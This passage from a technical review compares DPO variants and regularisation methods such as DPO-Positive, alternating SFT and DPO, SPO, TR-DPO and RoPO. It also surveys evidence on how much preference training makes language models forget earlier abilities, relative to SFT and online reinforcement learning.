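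Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) object in *LOOKALIKE* that the likelihood gradient and the preference gradient can conflict. Some conflict is unavoidable, because the likelihood term is meant to oppose the part of DPO's update that makes the chosen answer less likely. In this example, any coefficient between 0.025 and 0.083 makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. But that range differs between pairs, and it shrinks during training as DPO's weight on a pair declines. A fixed coefficient therefore makes the likelihood term stronger relative to DPO over time.

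The term also limits how far the probability of the chosen answers can fall. The DPO loss starts at 0.69 and can't go below zero, so widening margins can reduce it by at most 0.69. If the combined loss ends up lower than it started, the chosen answers' average log-probability has therefore fallen by less than $0.69/\alpha$. With a coefficient of 0.2, the limit is about 3.5 for a whole answer. Many versions divide the term by the answer's length, which makes the limit 3.5 per token. The divided term still pushes up the probability of chosen answers, but it guarantees very little, because a typical token could become 32 times less likely without exceeding the limit.

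Experiments with adding a likelihood term have had mixed results. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop in refusals. *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added one to DPO for a model with half a billion parameters. The term helped modestly on school mathematics, but not consistently on UltraFeedback prompts.

### DPO-Positive

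The DPO-Positive penalty of Pal and colleagues applies only when the chosen answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[m - \lambda \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right]\right)$$

Plain DPO gave the earlier models A and B the same loss of 0.31, although training had lowered the log-probability of B's chosen answer by 5 and of its rejected answer by 15. With a β of 0.1 and a λ of 5, DPO-Positive leaves A's loss at 0.31 but raises B's to 1.70, above the untrained model's 0.69.

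While the penalty is active, the chosen answer's gradient is multiplied by $1 + \lambda$, which is six in this example. The gradient terms for an opening that both answers share then no longer cancel, so training makes that opening more likely. Down-weighting the rejected answer has a similar effect, but the penalty switches off once the chosen answer's probability has recovered.

Because the penalty is inside $\sigma$ with the margin, a larger margin can offset it. If model B lowered the rejected answer by 40 instead of 15, its loss would return to 0.31 even though the chosen answer would still be down by 5. With a separate likelihood term, a larger margin can offset the drop in the chosen answer only up to the limit given above.

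Yang and colleagues tested DPO-Positive on mathematics pairs from Pal and colleagues' own work. It scored 76.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 77.3% for DPO. The penalty also made little difference on two tests of everyday and scientific reasoning that were not part of the training, where the two methods differed by at most 0.4 points.

### Why the last stage tends to win

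When DPO follows SFT, its loss contains no SFT examples, so the loss doesn't rise when those examples become less probable. Fernando and colleagues argue that a model trained in any such sequence gradually forgets what it learned in the first stage, and that developers should train on both objectives together.

The proof covers the opposite order, DPO followed by SFT. It shows that for some datasets, the final model stays a fixed distance from the best compromise between the two losses, however long each stage lasts. It doesn't establish how common such datasets are, and it assumes that only the network's output layer is trained.

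The experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model also ran DPO before SFT. The DPO loss rose during SFT, and the final model leaned towards the SFT objective even when the DPO stage was five times as long as the SFT stage. DPO can probably weaken the effects of an earlier SFT stage in the same way, but neither the proof nor these experiments show this.

The obvious remedy is to minimise a weighted sum of the DPO and SFT losses at every step. Since the losses use different data, this takes more memory and time, increasing running time by up to 58% for Llama 3 8B. Fernando and colleagues propose two methods that use less of both. The first, ALRIGHT, randomly picks one loss for each step, choosing DPO with probability $q$ and SFT otherwise. On average this optimises the same weighted sum, and in the simplified model the distance from the best compromise shrinks towards zero.

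MAXRIGHT replaces the coin with a comparison. It measures how far each loss is above the best value that training on that loss alone can reach, then works on whichever has the larger weighted gap:

$$q\,\big(f_{\text{DPO}} - f^*_{\text{DPO}}\big) \quad \text{or} \quad (1 - q)\,\big(f_{\text{SFT}} - f^*_{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

With equal weights, if the DPO loss is 0.1 above its best value and the SFT loss is 0.3 above its own, the next step trains on SFT, which has the larger gap. The method needs two extra training runs to estimate the best values, though developers can reuse the estimates. Measuring both gaps at every step was slow, so developers can measure them less often, but measuring every 1,000 steps made the model swing back and forth between the objectives.

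The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, and the win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4 Turbo preferred to those in a dialogue dataset. Each range covers three ways of dividing the training between DPO and SFT.

| Training | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One stage after the other | 72.7–73.2% | 57–66% |
| Weighted sum | 72.3–73.5% | 82–88% |
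| ALRIGHT | 72.7–75.5% | 86–88% |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4–74.2% | 84–87% |

All three joint methods had a far higher win rate than sequential training, so the gain comes from combining the objectives. Alternation mainly reduces the computing resources this takes. The evidence on knowledge is weaker. Fernando and colleagues write that their methods consistently beat the alternatives on MMLU, but the methods scored slightly lower in two of the six comparisons with sequential training. MMLU also doesn't directly test whether the model remembers its SFT examples.

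### Alternating SFT and DPO

Parikh and colleagues alternate on a fixed schedule. Their models write wrong answers for multiple-choice mathematics questions, each matching a particular student error, and explain the error behind a given wrong answer. During plain DPO, what the models wrote to explain errors became longer and less like teachers' explanations with each pass through the data.

They compared several remedies on the same pairs, which they built from 1,434 questions with teachers' explanations. The second column shows how often the model's wrong answer exactly matched the intended one. The third shows how often an AI judge considered the model's explanation equivalent to the teacher's.

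| Training | Wrong answers | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.76% | 46.68% |
| Plain DPO | 47.68% | 53.96% |
| DPO-Positive | 47.80% | 52.74% |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 49.14% | 52.44% |
| Alternating every batch | 49.66% | 55.74% |
| Alternating every epoch | 51.44% | 57.02% |

Alternation did best on both tasks, while the two added terms lowered the score for explanations. The full method, LookAlike, uses the model's own mistakes as rejected answers and refreshes the pairs after every epoch. Its scores were almost the same as those in the last row.

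When steps are small, alternating between SFT and DPO changes the weights in nearly the same way as adding the two updates together, so it does not remove the conflict between their gradients. Parikh and colleagues present alternation as a way around that conflict, but the balance between the losses may matter more. Alternation gives SFT and DPO the same number of full-strength steps, whereas the combined loss they tested multiplies the likelihood term by β, which is usually well below 1. A fair comparison would try several strengths for the likelihood term. They also evaluated only the task they trained for, so the experiment shows that alternation stabilises learning but does not test whether it preserves other skills.

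### Bilevel training

SPO, the method of Jian and colleagues, divides the work between two sets of weights. The original weights $\phi$ learn from SFT examples and a small set of added weights $\theta$ learns preferences. The aim is to minimise the DPO loss while $\phi$ stays as good as possible at SFT, given the current $\theta$. This is a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation inside another. In practice, SPO takes one trial SFT step from the current $\phi$ to estimate the best reachable SFT loss, $\mathcal{L}^*_{\text{SFT}}$, then trains both sets of weights on

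$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \kappa\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \mathcal{L}^*_{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

plus a term that penalises the model when the rejected answer's gradient is longer than the chosen one's. They describe this last term as a guard against rejected answers gaining probability. Their own inequality suggests a different use: if the chosen answer's gradient is at least as long as the rejected answer's, a small DPO step can't lower the chosen answer.

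On GSM8K, plain DPO did worse than SFT for both models, and SPO did better.

| Model | SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then SPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 44.3% | 35.4% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.5% | 49.6% | 54.4% |

SPO also beat DPO on UltraFeedback prompts with a 3-billion-parameter model. One AI judge gave SPO a win rate of 55.3% and DPO 50.5%, while another gave them 51.0% and 48.1%, so the target behaviour did not visibly suffer. But SPO continues SFT on correct answers throughout preference training, which could explain much of the gain on GSM8K. SPO also beat a version of DPO with an added likelihood term, though that term was tested at only one strength. Jian and colleagues suggest that the split between the weights reduces catastrophic forgetting, but they tested only the tasks in the training data.

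The theory behind SPO includes the incorrect claim that a small DPO step always widens the gap between the two answers' probabilities. With the gradients from the likelihood example above, this gap shrinks whenever the chosen answer is more than five times as likely as the rejected one. The step is only guaranteed not to shrink the margin, which is the gap between the answers' log-probabilities.

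### Updating the reference model

Gorbatovski and colleagues do nearly the opposite of holding the model in place. Their method, TR-DPO, updates the reference model during training. A hard update replaces it with a copy of the trained model every $\tau$ steps. A soft update moves its weights part of the way after every step:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta + (1 - \eta)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

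One argument for updating the reference model during training is that DPO's loss flattens as margins grow. If chosen answers have started to lose probability by then, further training can do little to reverse this. A hard update resets every margin to zero, which returns each pair's weight to one half.

For Llama 3 8B, hard updates every 32 steps raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% to 27.7%, and soft updates raised it to 27.3%. The gains were smaller for a version of the model that had already had preference training, from 40.3% to about 43%.

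TR-DPO models ended up further from the SFT model than DPO models did. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this distance isn't harmful in itself, though one could object that TR-DPO removes DPO's only constraint on it. They report that, at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, TR-DPO's answers received better ratings than DPO's. In a toy problem, TR-DPO also moved less probability to sequences outside the training data. This is good evidence that how a model moves away from the SFT model matters as well as how far it moves, but ratings of dialogue don't measure whether it kept unrelated skills.

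Updating the reference model too often can also do serious harm. With $\eta$ at 0.8, a 2.8-billion-parameter model lost to plain DPO in 75% of comparisons on Reddit summaries and won only 19%. At 0.6, it won slightly more often than it lost. If the soft update runs after every step, as the paper describes, a reference model with $\eta$ at 0.6 trails the trained one by less than a step on average. Margins therefore stay near zero, and DPO gives every pair a weight near one half. This is close to the unweighted "unlikelihood" method that produced gibberish in Rafailov and colleagues' experiment, so it is surprising that the 0.6 setting worked at all. Short training may have prevented a collapse.

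### LoRA and averaged weights

The weights that LoRA adds to a frozen matrix $W$ form a low-rank product, $BA$:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 4, $B$ and $A$ together contain 32,768, so training can change the model in far fewer ways.

Yang and colleagues tested whether keeping a model close to its starting point protects its knowledge. They trained Llama 3 8B on eight sets of common-sense questions, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They then trained it on general instructions with SFT and preference training, and tested it on the common-sense questions again.

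| Preference training | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of eight older tests | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, questions only | 3.4% | 85.0% | 74.2% |
| DPO | 11.6% | 83.8% | 73.0% |
| DPO-Positive | 9.4% | 81.4% | 63.2% |
| SimPO | 12.7% | 70.5% | 33.6% |
| IPO | 7.6% | 85.1% | 74.9% |
| DPO with LoRA | 9.4% | 85.0% | 74.4% |
| RoPO | 13.7% | 85.4% | 74.7% |

DPO with LoRA kept all of the older accuracy but gained less on the new task. Plain DPO lost only 1.2 points of the older accuracy, so there was little forgetting for LoRA to prevent. DPO-Positive did worse than plain DPO on both the new task and the old ones. SimPO scored below the 50% expected from guessing on BoolQ, which suggests that the model had stopped answering in the required form. Yang and colleagues saw models repeat the content of an option instead of naming it, or reply that they didn't know. Some of the measured forgetting is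 therefore a failure to answer in the required format rather than a loss of knowledge.

LoRA doesn't reliably prevent fluency damage either. The therapy model that repeated its questions was trained with LoRA, and so were the models whose explanations of student errors got worse after DPO.

Weight averaging limits the change after training is over. Developers take the weights from before and after preference training and use a mixture:

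$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1 - s)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + s\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Averaging the weights from before and after preference training requires no further training, so developers can test many values of $s$. If benefit and damage both grow in proportion to the change in the weights, averaging reduces both by the same fraction. Averaging is more useful when damage grows faster than benefit, as repetition can. Suppose preference training lowers the chance of stopping after a complete answer from 0.9 to 0.5, and that the corresponding logits change in proportion to the weights. Halfway between the two models, the chance of stopping is 0.75. By the earlier formula, the average number of extra copies is 0.33, compared with 0.11 before training and 1 after it. Half of the change in the weights therefore causes only a quarter of the additional repetition.

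Real networks may not respond so evenly. Lin and colleagues (2023) proposed a more elaborate version, adaptive model averaging, which trains separately for each objective and then combines the weights. Fernando and colleagues point out that it needs three sets of model weights, and that nobody knows how the mixing proportions relate to the best trade-off. A variant that needs fewer resources trains by imitation, which ties the result less closely to the original objectives.

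### RoPO's rotations

RoPO, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, restricts the kind of change that training can make. Each column of a weight matrix is one neuron's list of incoming weights, which has a length and a direction. They suspect that some of a model's knowledge lies in the angles between these directions, and that DPO damages it by crowding neurons together. To measure crowding, they use hyperspherical energy:

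$$\text{HE} = \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{1}{\lVert \hat{w}_i - \hat{w}_j \rVert}$$

where $\hat{w}_i$ is neuron $i$'s direction, scaled to length 1. The energy rises as directions move closer together. In the layers they examined, SFT lowered it and DPO raised it, more so with a smaller β. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show that crowding causes repetition or forgetting.

RoPO rotates all the neurons in a matrix together and lets training adjust their lengths:

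$$W' = m \cdot \left(R\,\frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the rotation and $m$ holds the lengths. Every neuron turns in the same way, so neither the angles between them nor the energy can change. RoPO builds $R$ from one rotation of the whole space and many small rotations, each in a plane. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes 16,383 trainable numbers, half as many as LoRA with a rank of 4. In total, RoPO trained about 0.015% as many parameters as ordinary DPO.

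Keeping the angles between neurons fixed doesn't by itself keep a model's behaviour the same. For example, two neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) output 1 and 0 for the input (1, 0). After a 90-degree rotation they are still perpendicular, but they output 0 and −1 for the same input. RoPO could therefore change a model a lot in principle, but in practice it kept both answers' probabilities about as steady as DPO did with β at 0.3, and it ranked pairs as accurately as ordinary DPO.

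In the test of older knowledge, RoPO scored best on both the new task and the old ones, though on the old ones it led DPO with LoRA by only 0.4 points. After mathematics training, it matched DPO's 77.3% on GSM8K and avoided most of DPO's small loss on ARC, a test of school science. The ARC score was 58.9% after SFT, 57.2% after DPO and 58.7% after RoPO.

Yang and colleagues measured repetition with a diversity score that combines Distinct-1 to Distinct-4. They report that every competing method except IPO clearly reduced diversity, and that no competitor beat RoPO on both diversity and answer quality. However, such scores tend to be higher for short texts, and RoPO tends to produce shorter answers than DPO, by 23% with Mistral 7B on AlpacaEval 2.

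Answer length also affects one of the main quality scores, which multiplies the win rate by the ratio of GPT-4's answer length to the model's. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, RoPO scored 24.0% with Mistral and DPO scored 14.8%, but RoPO's answers were 39% shorter. Removing the length adjustment, using average answer lengths, makes their win rates nearly equal. With Llama 2 13B, the answers were similar in length and RoPO still led 22.4% to 15.0%, so shorter answers don't explain all of its advantage.

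It is unclear whether the rotation protects knowledge or whether training so few parameters is enough to protect it. Yang and colleagues compared RoPO with DoRA, which also separates length from direction but lets the angles change. RoPO had higher win rates, but they didn't test DoRA on older knowledge. They also gave RoPO a learning rate 50 times that of LoRA, which may be why LoRA learned less of the new task. Running all three methods at several learning rates, and measuring repetition and older skills each time, would show whether fixed angles matter.

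## How much preference training forgets beyond fluency

A model can still write fluently after preference training but have lost some of its earlier abilities. The size of the measured loss depends on which abilities researchers test and which earlier model they use for comparison.

### The alignment tax

Researchers call the abilities a model loses during preference training its "alignment tax". The best-known early example is InstructGPT, from 2022, which scored below GPT-3 on four tests: SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a passage) and French-to-English translation. When its developers mixed pretraining text into the preference training, only the HellaSwag score rose back above GPT-3's.

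GPT-3 had only been pretrained, so this comparison combines the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning. Companies now often start from a released model that already follows instructions, so the losses that matter to them are those caused by further training.

### CapTrack's matched comparison

Thede and colleagues compare each trained model with the instruction-following version that its developer released. Their test suite, CapTrack, adapts 28 existing benchmarks to measure forgetting, which they define broadly to include changes in default behaviour. For example, they reword questions to see whether the answers change, ask for mathematics answers in a strict data format, and remove the question from the end of a long prompt to see how the model responds.

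Thede and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical training data. In the main experiment, SFT used 60,000 examples and DPO used 126,000 pairs, and each made one pass over its data. CapTrack reports changes relative to the starting score, so a fall from 80 to 76 is −5% and a fall from 20 to 16 is −20%, although both are drops of 4 points. They acknowledge that this makes models with high starting scores look more stable.

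SFT and DPO also had different learning rates in the main experiment. Thede and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. The average change was −12.66% for SFT and −2.71% for DPO, so DPO lost about a fifth as much. DPO's change in the main experiment was similar, at −2.43%.

Some of the forgetting after SFT was a change in writing style. In the legal runs, Gemma's answers scored 39.3% lower for length and detail and Llama's scored 35.8% lower, and both models used far fewer bullet points, tables and emojis. A law firm might prefer this style. But SFT also damaged the models' abilities. Llama's reasoning score fell by 8.2% after SFT and 1.2% after DPO. Gemma lost 11.3% on knowledge, mathematics and coding after SFT, while DPO largely preserved these skills.

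DPO causes small losses on average, but some are larger. Performance in other languages fell by about 9% in some models, although SFT again did worse, losing up to 29.4%. Qwen's performance at using software tools fell by 5.3%. Llama's score for refusing unsafe requests fell by 7.1%, a milder version of the damage that Razin and colleagues traced to likelihood displacement.

When DPO followed SFT, it recovered some of what SFT had lost. Llama's deficit in following instructions shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. Its answers went from covering 14.1% less of the expected content than the original model's to covering 4.8% more. Thede and colleagues caution that a recovered score may come from padding or rigid response patterns instead of a restored ability.

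Weaker learning can't explain why DPO forgot less than SFT in the legal runs, but it might in the medical ones. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, DPO improved five of the seven models more than SFT did. On a test of identifying causal claims in medical papers, SFT did better than DPO for all seven.

It is also unclear whether the models in CapTrack were trained with plain DPO. The paper prints the standard DPO loss, but its list of settings includes an unexplained "RPO α" of 0.2. In widely used training software, a setting of that name adds a likelihood term on the chosen answer. If CapTrack used that term, it measured DPO with added protection, at the same coefficient that Meta used for Llama 3.

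Models trained on general-purpose data forgot roughly as much overall as models trained on legal data, so the narrow subject matter was not the main cause of the forgetting. Larger models did not consistently forget less than smaller ones.

### Training on one preference after another

Developers often want to add a new preference to a model that has already learned another. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the earlier preference. They used DPO and LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on one objective and then on a second. They did this with four datasets, training on the two objectives in both orders for each.

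The table shows accuracy on the first objective, measured as the share of test pairs for which the trained model favours the chosen answer more than the original Llama model did. An accuracy of 50% means no overall change.

| Dataset | Order of training | Accuracy after first stage | Accuracy after second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% |
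| HelpSteer2 | Verbose, then coherent | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherent, then verbose | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction following | 82.4% | 84.1% |

The earlier preference weakened in five of the eight runs but never fell back to 50%. It held steady or improved in the other three. In PKU-SafeRLHF, many harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, and the model learned this distinction so strongly that later training on helpfulness didn't weaken it.

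On UltraFeedback, training on instruction following alone had already raised accuracy on honesty to 84.3%. The second stage was close to more training on the same thing, so the improvement is less surprising than it looks. On HH-RLHF, by contrast, training on harmlessness lowered accuracy on helpfulness to 38.1% before the model had seen any helpfulness pairs. Some of what looks like forgetting in sequential training is therefore a conflict between two goals, which would probably arise in any order.

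An average margin can also hide forgetting. When a model was trained on helpfulness and then on harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF, its average DPO margin on helpfulness pairs nearly doubled, from 0.62 to 1.23, but its accuracy on them fell by 10 points. Large gains on some pairs must have outweighed losses on many others.

For this reason, Bhandari and colleagues also followed each pair separately, with a margin that divides each answer's log-probability by its length:

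$$m_i = \frac{1}{T_w}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{T_l}\log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

They sorted the test pairs by this margin after the first stage and split them into quarters. When harmlessness followed helpfulness in HH-RLHF, the quarter with the lowest margins did not change on average, while the quarter with the highest lost 0.093 per token. In UltraFeedback, the highest quarter gained the most, 0.81 and 1.03 in the two orders.

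Part of the loss in HH-RLHF may come from sorting the pairs by margin. Pairs with an unusually high margin at one checkpoint tend to have a less extreme one at the next, even without any systematic change. Sorting by margins from a separate training run would largely remove this effect. Sorting can't explain the gains in UltraFeedback, which are in the opposite direction.

### A test for conflicting gradients

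If training on helpfulness directly undid training on harmlessness, the gradients of the two losses should point in opposite directions. Bhandari and colleagues checked this at several steps during the second stage by measuring the cosine between the gradient of the current loss and the gradient of the earlier objective's loss on a fixed batch. The average cosine was between −0.007 and +0.028 in every run, so the gradients were nearly perpendicular on average. The LoRA weights also moved at right angles to their first-stage direction, by 4.5% to 16.1% of their length.

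They conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause and that indirect drift is more likely. But the test lacks a control. Gradients from small batches are noisy, and with 84 million parameters, two batches from the *same* objective might also have a cosine near zero. Without measuring that cosine, it is hard to tell whether there is no conflict or whether noise hides it. Helpfulness accuracy fell to 38.1% after harmlessness training, which suggests that the two objectives did oppose each other on average.

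All these measurements score fixed answers rather than text the model generates, so the study could not have detected repetition or a failure to stop. Margins also cannot show likelihood displacement.

### Why online reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT

In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and learns from their scores. A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO with SFT on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new skill and keeping earlier abilities. As the new skill improved, scores on six benchmarks of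 earlier abilities barely moved with GRPO but dropped with SFT, most sharply when the new skill was mathematics.

Their explanation is that many different models can solve the same new task, and online training finds one close to the model it started from. In the invented example below, a prompt has two correct answers, and both trained models answer correctly 96% of the time.

| | Starting model | After online training | After SFT on answer B |
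|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer A | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Correct answer B | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Wrong answers | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| KL divergence from starting model | 0 | 1.27 | 2.42 |

Suppose A and B are both correct answers to a question, and a model is three times as likely to give A. Online training rewards whatever correct answers the model already gives, so that ratio stays the same. SFT trains the model to imitate examples, so if they all use B, the model learns to stop giving A without becoming more accurate.

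Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on this distance, which they measure on prompts $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the trained one. The two models are in the reverse of their usual order in the KL penalty, so the value is large when the trained model has become unlikely to give answers that the starting model would have given. Developers could track this value without access to any older tasks.

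To test the idea, they used a small image classifier that had learned two tasks and trained it further on one of them. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the changes in weights or internal activations explained only 34% to 58%. They also constructed the set of training labels that reaches full accuracy with the smallest possible KL divergence. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is strong evidence that the choice of target answers matters more than the training algorithm, at least in the small model.

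### Fresh answers or the KL penalty

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tried to find which of the differences between reinforcement learning and SFT matters for forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time, then tested them on other tasks, including mathematics and safety. The table shows, in percentage points, how Llama 3.1 8B's scores changed on the trained task (first number) and on average across the others (second number). REINFORCE is a simpler form of reinforcement learning than GRPO.

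| Trained task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |

Models trained with GRPO forgot about as little without the KL penalty as with it, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the protection against forgetting comes mainly from on-policy data. SFT caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each epoch, but severe forgetting when the answers were sampled only once, before training began. DPO on pairs sampled once from the SFT model may have the same weakness, since the model moves away from those answers as it trains.

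SFT's losses here are far larger than in CapTrack, probably in part because of the learning rate. In their comparison of SFT settings, Chen and colleagues used a default rate 100 times the one Thede and colleagues used. Cutting the rate tenfold reduced forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task, even with more epochs.

They also offer a theoretical explanation. SFT minimises the KL divergence from the ideal model to the trained one, which penalises the model for missing any answer in the training data. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the divergence in the other direction, which penalises answers that the ideal model would not give. In a simulation with separate components for old knowledge and the new task, SFT took probability from the old component to cover the new task, while reinforcement learning moved only the new one. With a single component, SFT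 forgot slightly less than reinforcement learning.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar result for a two-component model. SFT on new data alone drives the weight of the old component to zero, while reinforcement learning towards a target that includes the old behaviour can preserve it. But if the old behaviour has become rare, the model may never sample it during training, in which case online training can't restore it.

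### Where offline preference training fits

DPO trains on a fixed dataset, as SFT does, and pushes against bad answers, as reinforcement learning does. To find out which property affects forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods of training on science questions. GRPO and a version of REINFORCE that learned only from correct answers caused little forgetting. SFT and SimPO, which train on a fixed dataset, caused much more. Pushing against bad answers therefore neither caused nor prevented the forgetting.

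This seems to contradict CapTrack, where DPO caused far less forgetting than SFT. In CapTrack's additional runs with GRPO, models lost about 4% on average, slightly more than with DPO, and Llama's losses in following instructions and output formats were larger. Those runs covered only three models and used a learned reward model instead of a simple check for correct answers.

SimPO is a poor stand-in for DPO, however, because models trained with it forgot far more than those trained with DPO in Yang and colleagues' test of common-sense questions. The SimPO loss that Shenfeld and colleagues print also lacks the usual division by length, and the rejected answers came from another model, which may make squeezing more likely.

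The tasks also differ. Shenfeld and colleagues compared models at the same level of a new skill, so every method had to change the model enough to reach that level. Thede and colleagues trained gently, for one pass, on preferences about answers that the model could mostly write already. DPO may do little damage under those conditions but more when the model has to learn a new skill. A direct test would train the same model with SFT, DPO and GRPO on the same prompts, at several learning rates, and compare how much each method makes it forget for the same gain.

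### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

A quadratic curve relating forgetting to KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation for the image classifier and 71% for language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their estimates. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites the image classifier's 96% figure but describes the relationship as directly proportional rather than quadratic.

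Chen and colleagues report that the link did not always hold in their experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on models trained on new documents. The correlation was moderately positive for one dataset and often negative for the other, though each correlation used only six data points. *GFT* (2026) found that SFT moves furthest from the starting model, but it uses KL divergence as a stand-in for forgetting, so this finding is not a separate test of the link.

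Exceptions are to be expected because KL divergence is measured only on prompts from the new task, so it can't show which other abilities share the weights that training changed. In the document experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters lost 25 points in mathematics and 15 in following instructions, but less than 2 on a broad test of reasoning. The largest losses were in skills that the model had mostly gained after pretraining. KL divergence could therefore be a useful early warning, but it wouldn't replace tests of the abilities themselves.

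### What a retention test should record

Measuring forgetting requires comparing the model with the exact version from which preference training started, using the same prompts and decoding settings for both. If SFT comes first, developers should test the model after each stage. Otherwise they might blame DPO for damage that SFT caused, or credit it with adding abilities that it only restored.

Researchers also need to save the outcome for every question. If a model gets 30 questions wrong that it used to get right, and 30 right that it used to get wrong, its accuracy stays the same even though its results have changed on 60 questions. On a test of 500 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so small average changes mean little by themselves. Comparing results on the same questions before and after training gives a more precise estimate of the change. Counting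 answers in the wrong format separately from wrong answers also helps.

The tests should include open-ended writing as well as questions with a known answer. Developers can let the model finish its replies and record repetition, length, and how often it hits the output limit, under both greedy decoding and sampling. On a sample of fixed texts, they can record the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers separately, and the NLL of text unrelated to the training. KL divergence on new-task prompts and on unrelated prompts would show how far the change has spread. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) measures KL divergence on the older tasks.

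Studies need to compare forgetting with the gain on the trained task at several training strengths, because a model that has barely changed will always appear to have forgotten little. The table shows what the main studies recorded.

| Study | Gain on trained task | Older abilities | Refusals | Loops in generated text | Distance from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thede and colleagues | Yes | Broad set | Yes | No | No |
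| Bhandari and colleagues | Fixed answers only | No | Fixed answers only | No | Change in LoRA weights |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Yes | Six benchmarks | No | No | KL divergence |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Several tasks | Yes | No | KL divergence |

None of the four papers includes a measure of repetition in its main results. In CapTrack, a repetitive loop could even look like an improvement, because longer answers score higher for detail. Thede and colleagues used greedy decoding, which makes loops more common, and they could have counted the loops in their saved outputs with little extra work.

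### Which models the evidence covers

CapTrack includes the largest models, up to 80 billion parameters, but its GRPO runs stop at 14 billion. Bhandari and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model, using LoRA and a single random seed. The two main comparisons of SFT with online reinforcement learning used models of at most 8 billion parameters and based their rewards on correct answers rather than human preferences. Most evidence on DPO comes from further training of models that their developers had already finished.

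Shenfeld and colleagues say that the link between KL divergence and forgetting is unknown at frontier scale. None of these studies includes before-and-after measurements from the developer of a current frontier model. OpenAI published such measurements for InstructGPT, but that model dates from 2022. Benchmark scores for a finished model can't isolate the effect of preference training, because they combine the effects of every training stage. To isolate it, a developer would have to publish results for the checkpoints immediately before and after preference training.
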